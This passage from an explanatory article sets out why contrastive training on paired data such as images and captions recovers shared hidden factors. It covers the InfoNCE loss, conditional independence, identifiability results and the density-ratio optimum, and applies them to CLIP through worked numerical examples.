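# Why contrastive learning on paired data recovers shared factors, and how far this explains CLIP

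## What is contrastive training on paired data?

Contrastive learning trains neural networks on unlabeled pairs of observations, such as photographs and their captions. Training adjusts the networks until a photograph produces an output similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other photographs' captions. The best-known model trained this way is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. Engineers have since used CLIP's networks, and successors trained the same way, in image search, text-to-image generators and chatbots that accept pictures. It is less clear why the method works so well. Stuart and Wolf (2026) review a substantial body of theory in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* and conclude that a complete understanding is still missing.

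A pair is two observations recorded together, usually an image and its caption, though other recordings of one event also work. Vyas, Chang and colleagues at Meta train on sound, video and text, with ten contrastive losses for different pairings. Two random crops of a single photograph can also form a pair, with crops of other photographs as the mismatches. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the general form of this method, in which the partners are two "views" of one data point, and Stuart and Wolf count it as a special case of learning from paired data.

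An encoder is a network that turns an observation into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length), called the observation's embedding. Image-caption models have one encoder for images and one for captions. Both output vectors in the same space, so we can measure how close an image is to a caption. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026), the CLIP-style models turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 numbers, and do the same with a caption of up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

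### What the two halves of a pair have in common

A photograph of a heron at the edge of a canal might be posted with the caption "Grey heron fishing by the lock". The photograph and the caption come from the same scene, but not every part of the scene affects both. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) describes such a scene with unobserved variables and groups them by how they affect the pair.

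A shared factor has a single value that influences both members of a pair. For example, the bird's species determines both the noun in the caption and much of what the camera recorded. Daunhawer and colleagues call these factors "content".

A style factor also influences both members of a pair, but its value may differ between them. For example, the bird's plumage is slate-blue in the photograph but "grey" in the caption. Another writer might have put "blue" or "silver", because the exact shade influences the word without determining it.

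A private factor influences only one member of a pair. For example, ripples on the water and camera sensor noise affect only the photograph, while spelling and word order affect only the caption.

In the formal model, the photograph is a function of the shared factors, the style factors and its own private factors. The caption is a different function of the same shared factors, a randomly altered copy of the style factors, and its own private factors. Every style factor has some chance of changing between photograph and caption, and the private factors are statistically independent of everything else. Shared factors may influence style, as they do here, since herons tend to be grey.

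Whether a factor is shared, private or style depends on the pair as much as on the scene. If caption writers never mention the weather, the weather is private to the photograph. Two crops of the heron picture still share the species, but the bird's position in the frame, which a caption might not mention, becomes a style factor because it differs from crop to crop.

### The loss

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the encoders are doing. The standard choice is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Their pairs consisted of a stretch of a sequence and an observation some steps later in it. Given one member of a pair, the encoders have to identify its true partner among several candidates. The other candidates, called negatives, are observations taken from other pairs.

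Suppose a batch, the set of examples that goes into one training step, holds $N$ pairs of an image $x_i$ and a caption $t_i$. The image encoder $f$ and the text encoder $g$ produce embeddings, which the model rescales to length 1. Write $s_{ij}$ for the dot product of the embedding of image $i$ with the embedding of caption $j$. For vectors of length 1 this is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, −1 when they are opposed. The InfoNCE loss from images to captions is

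$$L_{x\to t} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The numerator contains the similarity of image $i$ to its own caption. The denominator sums the same quantity over all $N$ captions in the batch, including the correct one. The fraction therefore lies between 0 and 1, and is treated as the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. The negative logarithm turns a high probability into a small penalty and a low one into a large penalty (this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier). Uniform guessing gives a loss of $\log N$. The temperature, $\tau$, is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability.

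Nothing singles out the image as the one that asks the question. The symmetric version also starts from each caption and looks for its image, then averages the two:

$$L_{t\to x} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{x\to t}+L_{t\to x}\right)$$

Papers define the loss with different constants. Daunhawer and colleagues sum over the batch instead of averaging, and Stuart and Wolf put an extra $1/N$ inside the denominators. For a fixed batch size, these choices only rescale or shift the loss, so they don't change where its minimum is.

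A batch of three shows the arithmetic. Let the pairs be a heron, a swan and a bicycle, each with its caption, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these (invented) similarities:

| | heron caption | swan caption | bicycle caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| heron photograph | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| swan photograph | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| bicycle photograph | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Dividing by $\tau = 0.1$ multiplies every entry by 10 before the exponential. For the heron photograph, the three terms are $e^3 \approx 20.1$, $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to about 28.5. The right caption gets probability 20.1/28.5, or 0.71, so the penalty is $-\log 0.71 \approx 0.35$. The penalty is 0.17 for the swan photograph and 0.07 for the bicycle photograph, and the average over all three is 0.195.

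The columns give the other direction, from caption to photograph. The loss is 0.17 for the heron caption, 0.41 for the swan caption and 0.04 for the bicycle caption, an average of 0.204. The symmetric loss is the mean of the averages for the two directions, about 0.20, compared with $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for uniform guessing. The swan caption has the highest loss of the three because the heron photograph lies nearly as close to it as the swan photograph does.

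The gradient of the loss determines how a training step adjusts these similarities. In the heron photograph's row, the step pushes up the similarity to the true caption in proportion to 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. It pushes down the similarity to the swan caption in proportion to that caption's probability, 0.26, and the similarity to the bicycle caption in proportion to 0.04. Most of the downward push falls on the swan caption because it is the mismatch hardest to tell from the match. The bicycle caption gets little because it is already far from the photograph.

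A caption used as a negative may still fit the photograph, which makes it a false negative. For example, if the third pair had been another heron with the caption "Heron on the towpath", the loss would have treated that caption as a mismatch for the first photograph, although it describes that photograph well enough.

Lowering the temperature makes small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. With $\tau = 1$, the heron photograph's own caption would have a probability of only 0.38, slightly above the one in three expected from guessing. With the same three similarities, the probability would be 0.80 at $\tau = 0.07$ and almost 1 at $\tau = 0.01$.

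Large batches need a temperature $\tau$ below 1 because cosine similarities only range from −1 to 1. With $\tau = 1$ and 32,768 candidates, a perfect match would get a probability of about 0.02%, even if every negative scored −1. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.07 raises that probability to 98%, even if the negatives all score 0.

### How CLIP learned, and how well it classifies

Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP with this symmetric loss on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The text encoder was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. For the image encoder, they tried both convolutional networks and transformers. The models were modest in size by present standards, and one widely used version has 86 million parameters in its image encoder and 63 million in its text encoder, according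 to Char and colleagues.

Each training step took 32,768 pairs, ran every image and every caption through its encoder, and compared all images with all captions. That makes about 1.07 billion similarities, of which 32,768 belong to true pairs. The negatives require no extra data, since each caption is the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for the other 32,767. The temperature started at 0.07, and training adjusted it along with the encoders' weights.

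This method is still in use. *Clipstral* (2026), the technical report on an encoder that the French company Mistral released in November 2026, describes training with the same symmetric InfoNCE loss and learned temperature, but at a larger scale. The training images come from a pool of about 7.6 billion pairs, and each step uses about 150,000 pairs.

Larger batches seem to help. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) doubled the batch size from about 32,000 to 64,000 pairs per step and gained 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition with 1,000 categories. They attribute the gain to larger batches being more likely to contain negatives that are hard to reject. But the change also doubled the number of examples the model processed during training, so the gain can't be attributed to batch size alone.

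CLIP can sort images into categories without any further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a few stock sentences, such as "a photo of a heron", runs them through the text encoder, and averages the embeddings for each class. CLIP then assigns a new image to the class whose averaged embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. In 2021 the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly this way. That matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, although CLIP had used none of those images. Current models of the same type reach about 85%. Bolya and colleagues report 85.4% for their largest one, which still had the best image-classification average in Mistral's November 2026 comparison of open-weight encoders.

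A second test uses no captions. It trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on embeddings from a frozen image encoder. The experimenter computes an embedding for each labelled image and fits only the weights that turn an embedding into one score per class. This classifier can only draw flat boundaries through the embedding space, so if it succeeds, the classes were already easy to separate there. For a large CLIP model with a zero-shot accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet, *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a linear-probe accuracy of 84.3%.

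The gap between those figures is expected, because the probe uses ImageNet's training labels. But the two tests also measure different things, so one score can fall while the other doesn't. Char and colleagues trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders on two caption datasets. For most image encoders, enlarging the text encoder past a certain size lowered zero-shot accuracy, while linear-probe accuracy kept rising or levelled off. Zero-shot classification depends on how well images and sentences line up with each other. A probe can succeed even when they line up badly, provided the images are well arranged among themselves.

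CLIP's only supervision is which caption came with which photograph. Captions often name the thing in the picture, but the text encoder starts from random weights, so "heron" is at first an arbitrary string to it. No term in the loss compares one photograph with another, and when two photographs of herons are in the same batch, the loss pushes each away from the other's caption. It is therefore puzzling that photographs of the same kind of thing end up close together. Cao and colleagues also list a test of the same CLIP model that uses no text and no trained classifier. Each ImageNet image takes the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, which labels 79.8% of the images correctly.

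## Why can one observation serve as a weak label for another?

A weak label is a noisy, incomplete or indirect substitute for the true value of a variable. An ordinary bird classifier learns from photographs that a person has marked "heron" or "swan". CLIP has only captions to learn from, but the bird in a photograph is probably also the reason why its caption mentions one. Daunhawer and colleagues describe paired observations in this way, as weak labels for a shared factor that nobody observes. The argument runs as follows:

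1. A hidden factor, such as the bird's species, influences both the photograph and the caption.
2. The photograph's other causes are unrelated to the caption's other causes. Sensor noise has no bearing on spelling.
3. So if something in the photograph helps to predict the caption, it must do so by carrying information about the hidden factor.
4. An encoder that learns to match photographs with captions therefore has to extract that factor, even though the training data never contain its value.

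The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is doubtful for captions. A keen birdwatcher takes closer pictures and also writes more exact names, so the photographer's expertise affects both the image and the caption. Experimenters can sometimes choose pairs that make step 2 more plausible. In *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features*, Wang, de Laittre and colleagues (2026) took recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had watched the same film clip, and paired the activity of different mice at the same moment of the film. One mouse's running speed has little to do with another's, so what the recordings have in common should come mostly from the film. After further training that also paired the activity with the film, the embeddings distinguished responses one frame (33 milliseconds) apart with about 99% accuracy. Step 2 could still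 fail here, since a startling scene could arouse all the mice at once.

### Conditional independence and the noisy label

Here $x$ is the photograph, $t$ is the caption and $z$ is the hidden factor. The formal version of step 2 is that $x$ and $t$ are conditionally independent given $z$, which means that once $z$ is known, the photograph provides no further information about the caption.

$$p(x,t\mid z)=p(x\mid z)\,p(t\mid z), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p(t\mid x,z)=p(t\mid z)$$

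Step 3 then takes one line. Since $z$ is unknown, the prediction of the caption is an average over its possible values:

$$p(t\mid x)=\sum_z p(t\mid z)\,p(z\mid x)$$

The photograph affects the predicted captions only through $p(z\mid x)$, the probability of each value of the factor given the photograph. Two photographs that are equally likely to show a heron therefore lead to the same predicted captions, however much they differ otherwise.

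For the heron picture, $z$ has to include the species and also style factors, such as the shade of the plumage. The argument applies to everything that links the photograph and caption, even if nobody wants a classifier for it.

In the simplest case, $z$ is 1 if the scene contains a heron and 0 if it doesn't, and $t$ is 1 if the caption mentions a heron and 0 if not. Captions make two kinds of error. Let $e_0$ be the probability that a caption mentions a heron when there is none, and $e_1$ the probability that it leaves out a heron that is there. Conditional independence means that these rates don't depend on the photograph once $z$ is fixed. Then

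$$P(t=1\mid x)=(1-e_1)\,P(z=1\mid x)+e_0\,\bigl(1-P(z=1\mid x)\bigr)=e_0+(1-e_0-e_1)\,P(z=1\mid x)$$

This is a straight line, and it slopes upward if the two error rates add up to less than 1. A photograph that is more likely to show a heron is then more likely to have a caption that mentions one. A model that predicts the captions perfectly therefore ranks the photographs in the same order as a model trained on the true labels would.

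Suppose that both error rates are 0.2. If a photograph has a 0.9 probability of showing a heron, the probability that its caption mentions one is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. If the photograph's probability is 0.3, the caption's is 0.38. This formula leaves 0.5 unchanged, keeps higher probabilities above 0.5 and keeps lower ones below it. A classifier that answers "heron" when the probability is above 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions with either set of probabilities, even though one caption in five is wrong.

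The noise does shrink the gap between the two photographs from 0.6 to 0.36, and estimating the gap with the same relative precision takes about four times as many captions as true labels.

Equal error rates are a special case. Caption writers rarely mention a heron that isn't there but often leave out one that is, so more realistic values might be $e_0=0.01$ and $e_1=0.6$. The two photographs now get 0.36 and 0.13. Even a photograph that certainly shows a heron would get only 0.40, so a classifier with the old threshold of one half would never answer "heron". The correct threshold is $(1+e_0-e_1)/2$, about 0.2 here. The ranking of the photographs doesn't change, but finding the threshold requires some knowledge of the error rates, which a few labelled photographs would provide.

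The same reasoning extends to many classes. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2023) write the probabilities of the noisy labels as the true class probabilities multiplied by a matrix of error rates. In their model, a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels switch at random to one of the other $r-1$ classes. The true class remains the most common label as long as $\gamma<(r-1)/r$. With 1,000 classes, this holds as long as fewer than 99.9% of the labels are wrong.

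That tolerance assumes unlimited data and purely random errors, and the signal weakens long before the error rate reaches the limit. Cui and colleagues analyse training in which two images form a pair if their noisy labels match. They show that errors multiply the difference in similarity between same-class and different-class images by $(1-r\gamma/(r-1))^2$, where $r$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ is the fraction of wrong labels. With ten classes and 60% wrong labels, one ninth of the difference remains. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, training on noisy labels did better than contrastive training without labels when the noise was low and worse when it was high.

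### When the errors depend on the photograph

The derivation fails if the error rates vary between photographs. Suppose people often write "cow" when a photograph shows grass. A meadow that looks empty might have a 0.1 probability of containing a cow (behind the hedge, say), but with $e_0=0.7$ and $e_1=0.05$ for grassy scenes, its caption mentions a cow with probability 0.73. For a clear photograph of a cow on a beach, the probability that a cow is present might be 0.95, but with $e_0=0.02$ and $e_1=0.5$ for beaches, the caption mentions it with probability only 0.48. Ranking the photographs by how likely their captions are to mention a cow would therefore put the meadow above the beach, even though the beach is far more likely to contain one.

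More data would not help, because even a model that predicts these captions perfectly has learned the mixture of cows and grass that they reflect. In terms of the four steps, grass is a second factor that influences both photograph and caption. The encoder still extracts what the two have in common, but that now includes grass as well as the presence of a cow.

Conditional independence fails here because the captions themselves respond to the grass. It could still hold if cows tended to stand on grass but caption writers looked only for cows. Grass would then be evidence about $z$, and a model trained on true labels would use it too.

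A milder form of the problem is probably common. Writers mention a heron that fills the frame but leave out one in the distance, so $e_1$ rises as the bird gets smaller. Such captions indicate whether an image contains a heron worth mentioning more reliably than whether it contains a heron at all.

### A pair does not name its cause

The variable $t$ in the derivation was almost a class label, since its value was a noisy answer to a question about herons. Most pairs provide less information. Pairing two crops of one photograph, or recordings from two mice watching the same moment of a film, indicates that the observations have a common cause but doesn't identify it.

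In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) distinguish labels from what they call match pairing. A label gives the learning algorithm a factor's value. With match pairing, the algorithm receives two observations and the information that they agree on a particular factor, but not the shared value. Their example is a collection of photographs of different people wearing the same glasses, which is easier to assemble than labels for styles of glasses. Image-caption training provides even less information, because nobody records which factors a photograph shares with its caption.

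A class label also connects all the photographs marked "heron" across the data set, while a pairing connects only its own two members. Pairing doesn't show whether two pairs have the same cause, which is how false negatives arise. Captions fall in between, because the word "heron" recurs in many of them.

### Why unpaired photographs are not enough in general

Photographs alone may not be enough to recover the hidden factors, though using only them would be simpler. One could fit a model in which a few independent hidden variables generate the images, and read the factors off the fitted model, but very different models can fit equally well.

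Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Their counterexample is a computer that simulates coin tosses by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reporting heads if the number is at least zero. The frequency of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so we cannot recover $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately, however many tosses we observe.

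Independent component analysis (ICA) aims to recover independent hidden variables from mixtures of them. This is possible if the mixing is linear and the variables aren't Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that it is impossible if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function and the observations are independent draws. Their construction uses any two observed quantities to compute a new one that is independent of the first.

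For example, suppose the two quantities are a photograph's brightness and greenness, which are correlated. We can replace greenness with its percentile among photographs of the same brightness. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every level of brightness, so it is independent of brightness, and the two together still determine the original greenness. Brightness therefore qualifies as one of the independent hidden factors. But if we start from greenness instead, the same construction makes greenness a hidden factor. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, because independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as a hidden factor.

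Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, the goal of giving each factor its own part of the embedding. Any two or more independent continuous factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one while the joint distribution stays the same. A generator that starts from the scrambled variables can produce the same images as the original. An algorithm given only the images can't distinguish the two generators, so the factors it learns will be thoroughly mixed relative to at least one generator's factors.

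"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 trained models, covering six methods and seven data sets. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors.

These theorems establish that independence and unlimited data aren't sufficient to separate continuous factors when the generator can be arbitrary. They don't show that photographs alone are useless. Real scenes have structure that a suitable network might exploit, as the 2018 paper points out, and sorting photographs into herons and swans is a different task, which is easier if the two kinds already form distinct clusters. Where the theorems do apply, the missing information has to come from somewhere else. According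 to Hyvärinen and colleagues, it can come from the order of observations in time, or from a second observed variable that affects the distribution of the hidden ones. The other member of a pair is a natural candidate for that second variable.

### What pairs add

Shu and colleagues worked out what match pairing guarantees by splitting disentanglement into two properties. Suppose one part of a learned code is supposed to represent an object's size. The code is consistent if the size never changes while that part stays fixed, and restrictive if changing that part changes only the size. They proved that a model which reproduces the distribution of pairs matched on size must be consistent for size but need not be restrictive, so changing the "size" part might also change the colour.

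In practice the models did better than the theorem guarantees. Across 864 models trained on computer-generated images of simple shapes, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, even though each model was trained for only one of them. The supervision did not guarantee this correlation, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to tendencies of the networks, though they leave the reason open. Even in this small, controlled setting, the pairs explain only part of the result.

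*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement to know which factors a pair shares. In its model, the second image keeps a random subset of the first image's factors and draws new values for the rest. The paper proves that such pairs determine every factor separately, up to a relabelling of the factors and a change of scale within each. The proof requires that, for every factor, there are groups of pairs that have only that factor in common. For example, if some pairs share object type and colour, and others share object type and size, then object type is the only factor shared in both groups. The proof also assumes independent continuous factors, a smooth invertible generator and knowledge of how many factors change.

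Their experiment compared six methods that learn from single images with methods that learn from pairs, on five data sets with known factors. The pair-based methods had to estimate which factors had changed. The score below is high if each coordinate of the learned code helps predict only one factor. The figures are medians over many training runs on pairs in which the number of changed factors varied at random.

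| Data set | Best method using single images | Pair-based method (Ada-GVAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes in a room) | 70.9% | 94.6% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 27.8% | 54.0% |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| MPI3D (real images of a robot arm) | 28.7% | 40.1% |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 32.7% | 33.8% |

Pairs helped a great deal on four of the data sets and hardly at all on the fifth. Even on the robot images, the score remained far from perfect. The result is good evidence that pairing can supply information that single images lack, but the setup differs considerably from CLIP's. The experimenters built the pairs from known factor values, both images in a pair came from the same generator, and the models learned by reconstructing the images, not by contrasting them with negatives. Results for contrastive training on two different kinds of data came later.

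### Older versions of the idea

Canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, is the linear counterpart of the four-step argument. It takes two sets of measurements on the same subjects and finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Much later, statisticians showed that the method corresponds to a model in which the two sets are connected only by a shared hidden factor with a bell-curve distribution.

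Becker and Hinton applied the principle to neural networks in 1992. Two networks received neighbouring patches of a random-dot stereogram, an image pair in which a surface is visible only through small shifts between the left-eye and right-eye views. Training maximised the information that each network's output carried about the other's. Because the dots were random, the outputs could match only if both networks computed the depth of the surface. Two years later, Virginia de Sa trained classifiers for two senses to produce matching outputs, because a cow comes into view without a label but often with a "moo".

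Blum and Mitchell's co-training (1998) combined the idea with a small number of labels. A web page has two descriptions, the words on the page and the words in links to it. A rough classifier based on one description can produce labels for training a classifier on the other. If the two descriptions are conditionally independent given the page's true class, the first classifier's mistakes act as random noise with unequal error rates, as in the derivation above.

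### Conditional independence is not redundancy

Blum and Mitchell assumed that the two descriptions are independent given the class, and that either description alone is enough to determine the class. Either assumption can hold without the other, though later authors often treat them as one.

The second is a strict form of the redundancy assumption, according to which either member of a pair alone contains nearly all the information needed for some task. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2021), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, state it in terms of a target $y$, the quantity to predict. They define

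$$\varepsilon_x=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,t])^2\bigr], \qquad \varepsilon_t=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[y\mid t]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,t])^2\bigr]$$

The first number measures how much worse the best prediction from the photograph alone is than the best prediction from the photograph and caption together. The second measures the same for the caption alone. The photograph and caption are redundant when both numbers are small. This definition depends on the task and does not involve a hidden factor.

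Two crops of one heron photograph can be redundant, in that either may be enough to identify the species, without being conditionally independent given the species. The crops also share the same light, water and camera, so one helps a lot in predicting the other even when the species is fixed.

Noise can produce the reverse case. Suppose that half of all scenes contain a heron, and that the photograph and caption each correctly indicate whether one is present 80% of the time, independently given the truth. When both indicate a heron, the probability that one is present is 94%, compared with 80% when only one of the two is available. Each therefore adds information that the other lacks, even though conditional independence holds exactly.

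The two assumptions also support different conclusions. Tosh and colleagues consider inferring the caption from the photograph, then predicting $y$ from the inferred caption. They prove that the mean squared distance between this prediction and the best prediction using both the photograph and the caption is at most $\varepsilon_x+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_t}+\varepsilon_t$. If both shortfalls are 0.01, the bound is 0.04. The proof does not need conditional independence. In the 80% example, however, both shortfalls are about 0.042 and the bound is 0.17, which is worse than the 0.13 from always answering "50%". The redundancy bound is therefore not useful in that example, while conditional independence still guarantees that the captions rank the photographs correctly.

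Tosh and colleagues point out that some hidden variable always makes the two members of a pair conditionally independent, because the pair itself, $(x,t)$, is such a variable. Assuming conditional independence is therefore informative only if we specify a simpler variable, such as the species.

Neither assumption is generally safe for photographs and captions. Conditional independence given the species fails whenever the scenery influences the wording. Redundancy depends on the question, since a caption may identify the bird in the picture but contain nothing about the weather. Huang, Srivastava and Wang (2026) treat the two as distinct premises in *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition*, and note that redundancy often fails on real prediction tasks because each source carries useful signals of its own.

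## What does the contrastive loss compute at its minimum?

The four-step argument was about a model that predicts captions from photographs. CLIP only scores how well each caption fits each photograph, so to apply the argument to it, we need to know which scores minimize the loss.

The answer depends on the density ratio,

$$\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}=\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}$$

This ratio is how many times more often photograph $x$ and caption $t$ occur together than they would if the captions were shuffled. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). Heron captions are more common beside heron photographs than in general, so their ratio is above 1 and their PMI is positive. For an unrelated photograph and caption, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Combinations rarer than chance have negative PMI.

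### The best possible score

Take one photograph $x$ and $N$ captions in random order. One caption is the photograph's partner, so it comes from the distribution $p(t\mid x)$. The others belong to other photographs, so they come from the overall distribution $p(t)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $j$ is the partner is proportional to $p(t_j\mid x)$ times the product of $p(t_k)$ over all the other captions. Dividing by the product of $p(t_k)$ over all $N$ captions gives

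$$P(j\text{ is the partner})=\frac{p(t_j\mid x)/p(t_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}p(t_k\mid x)/p(t_k)}$$

Cross-entropy is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The model's probabilities have the same form, with $\exp S(x,t)$ in place of $p(t\mid x)/p(t)$, where $S(x,t)$ is the model's score (in CLIP, the cosine similarity divided by the temperature). The two fractions agree for every possible batch only if

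$$\exp S(x,t)=a(x)\,\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

The positive factor $a(x)$ is there because multiplying the numerator and the denominator by the same number changes nothing. It may differ from one photograph to the next. The other half of the symmetric loss, from captions to photographs, leads to the same equation with a factor $b(t)$ that may differ between captions. If both equations hold, $a(x)$ equals $b(t)$ for every combination, so both are one constant. The best possible score is therefore

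$$S^*(x,t)=\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+\text{constant}$$

Van den Oord and colleagues made this argument for the one-directional loss in 2018. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues state the result for the symmetric loss in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024). The same scores are optimal for any batch of two or more pairs, so if large batches help, they must do so by making these scores easier to reach.

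The derivation holds even with false negatives. They lower the score between heron photographs and captions that fit them, but such captions are also the true partners of heron photographs more often than chance, and those training steps raise the score. The two effects balance when the score equals the PMI plus the constant.

In *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025), Baptista, Stuart and Tran describe the result as fitting a joint distribution. They start with the shuffled data, in which photographs and captions are independent, and "tilt" it by multiplying the probability of each combination by $\exp S(x,t)$, up to normalization. Stuart and Wolf show that, as the batch grows, the CLIP loss becomes a measure of how far the tilted distribution's predictions are from the true ones, averaged over predicting captions from photographs and photographs from captions. The encoders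 only have to model the dependence between photographs and captions, so CLIP can reach the minimum without learning what makes a photograph look realistic or a sentence grammatical, except where that helps with matching.

### From co-occurrence to the hidden factor

So far, nothing in the derivation mentions a hidden factor. Suppose now that the photograph and caption are conditionally independent given a factor $z$ with a limited number of values, such as the species of bird. The joint probability is then a sum over those values:

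$$p(x,t)=\sum_z P(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,p(t\mid z)$$

Bayes' rule replaces $p(x\mid z)$ with $P(z\mid x)\,p(x)/P(z)$, and does the same for the caption. Dividing by $p(x)\,p(t)$ leaves

$$\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}=\sum_z\frac{P(z\mid x)\,P(z\mid t)}{P(z)}$$

The left side contains only how often photographs and captions occur together, which we can estimate from the training data. The right side contains two posteriors, the probabilities of each value of the hidden factor given the photograph and given the caption. Although nobody has recorded the factor, the best possible scores depend on the photograph only through the first posterior.

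The sum, which equals the density ratio, is the inner product of a vector for the photograph and a vector for the caption. The photograph's vector has one entry per value of $z$, equal to $P(z\mid x)/\sqrt{P(z)}$, and the caption's vector is defined in the same way. The ratio is large when the photograph and the caption both indicate the same value, and larger still when that value is rare. If 1% of scenes contain a heron, the ratio is 100 for a photograph and a caption that both certainly come from heron scenes. It is 0 if the photograph certainly shows a heron and the caption certainly describes a swan.

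The formula also helps explain why the embeddings of heron photographs end up close together. Two photographs with the same posterior have the same ratio with every caption, so at the minimum they have the same score with every caption. If the caption embeddings span the whole space, only one vector gives those scores, so the two photographs must have the same embedding.

As before, $z$ has to include everything that links the photograph to the caption, including any scenery that affects the wording. (For a continuous factor, the sum becomes an integral.)

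### Dogs, cats and pets

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dog and cat photographs, each with a one-word caption. Dog photographs have the caption "dog" with probability 0.6, "cat" with probability 0.1 and "pet" with probability 0.3. For cat photographs, the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" are swapped. Overall, "dog" and "cat" each make up 35% of captions, and "pet" makes up 30%.

Take a photograph that shows a dog with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.3/0.35, or 6/7, that a photograph with the caption "dog" shows a dog. The formula then gives 0.9 × (6/7)/0.5 + 0.1 × (1/7)/0.5 = 1.57. The other entries follow in the same way:

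| | "dog" | "cat" | "pet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with P(dog) = 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Photograph with P(dog) = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Photograph with P(dog) = 0.1 | 0.43 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

The "pet" column is constant, so a model can give "pet" the same score with every photograph without increasing its loss. Pairs with that caption therefore don't help it tell dogs from cats. If every caption were "pet", every entry in the table would be one, and the model could not learn to distinguish the two animals however much data it had.

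This depends on what else is in the collection. If we add as many bicycle photographs as there are dog and cat photographs combined, all with the caption "bicycle", the ratio of "pet" with any dog or cat photograph becomes 2, and its ratio with any bicycle photograph is 0. The caption "pet" still doesn't distinguish dogs from cats, but it now gives them something in common.

The example also shows that the loss can be high even at its minimum. For large batches, the smallest possible loss is about $\log N$ minus the mutual information (the average PMI over true pairs). If half of the photographs in the original collection have P(dog) = 0.9 and the other half have 0.1, the mutual information is only 0.12. A perfect model would therefore score barely better than guessing, because thousands of other photographs have the same captions, but its embeddings could still separate the two kinds of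 photograph completely.

### Factorizing a table of co-occurrences

The density ratios form an enormous table, with a row for every possible photograph and a column for every possible caption. An encoder pair with $d$-dimensional embeddings approximates each entry by a dot product. This is a matrix factorization, because it approximates the whole table by the product of two thin ones.

The connection is older than CLIP. As Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024) recount in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, word2vec learned word vectors in 2013 by predicting which words occur near one another, and Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that those vectors encode PMI. In Levy and Goldberg's analysis, the rows and columns of the table are both words.

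HaoChen and colleagues made the link exact for crops of images in 2021, according to *Beyond Spectral Decomposition* (2024), by replacing InfoNCE with a loss that is easier to analyse. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, extended it to images and captions. Their spectral loss is

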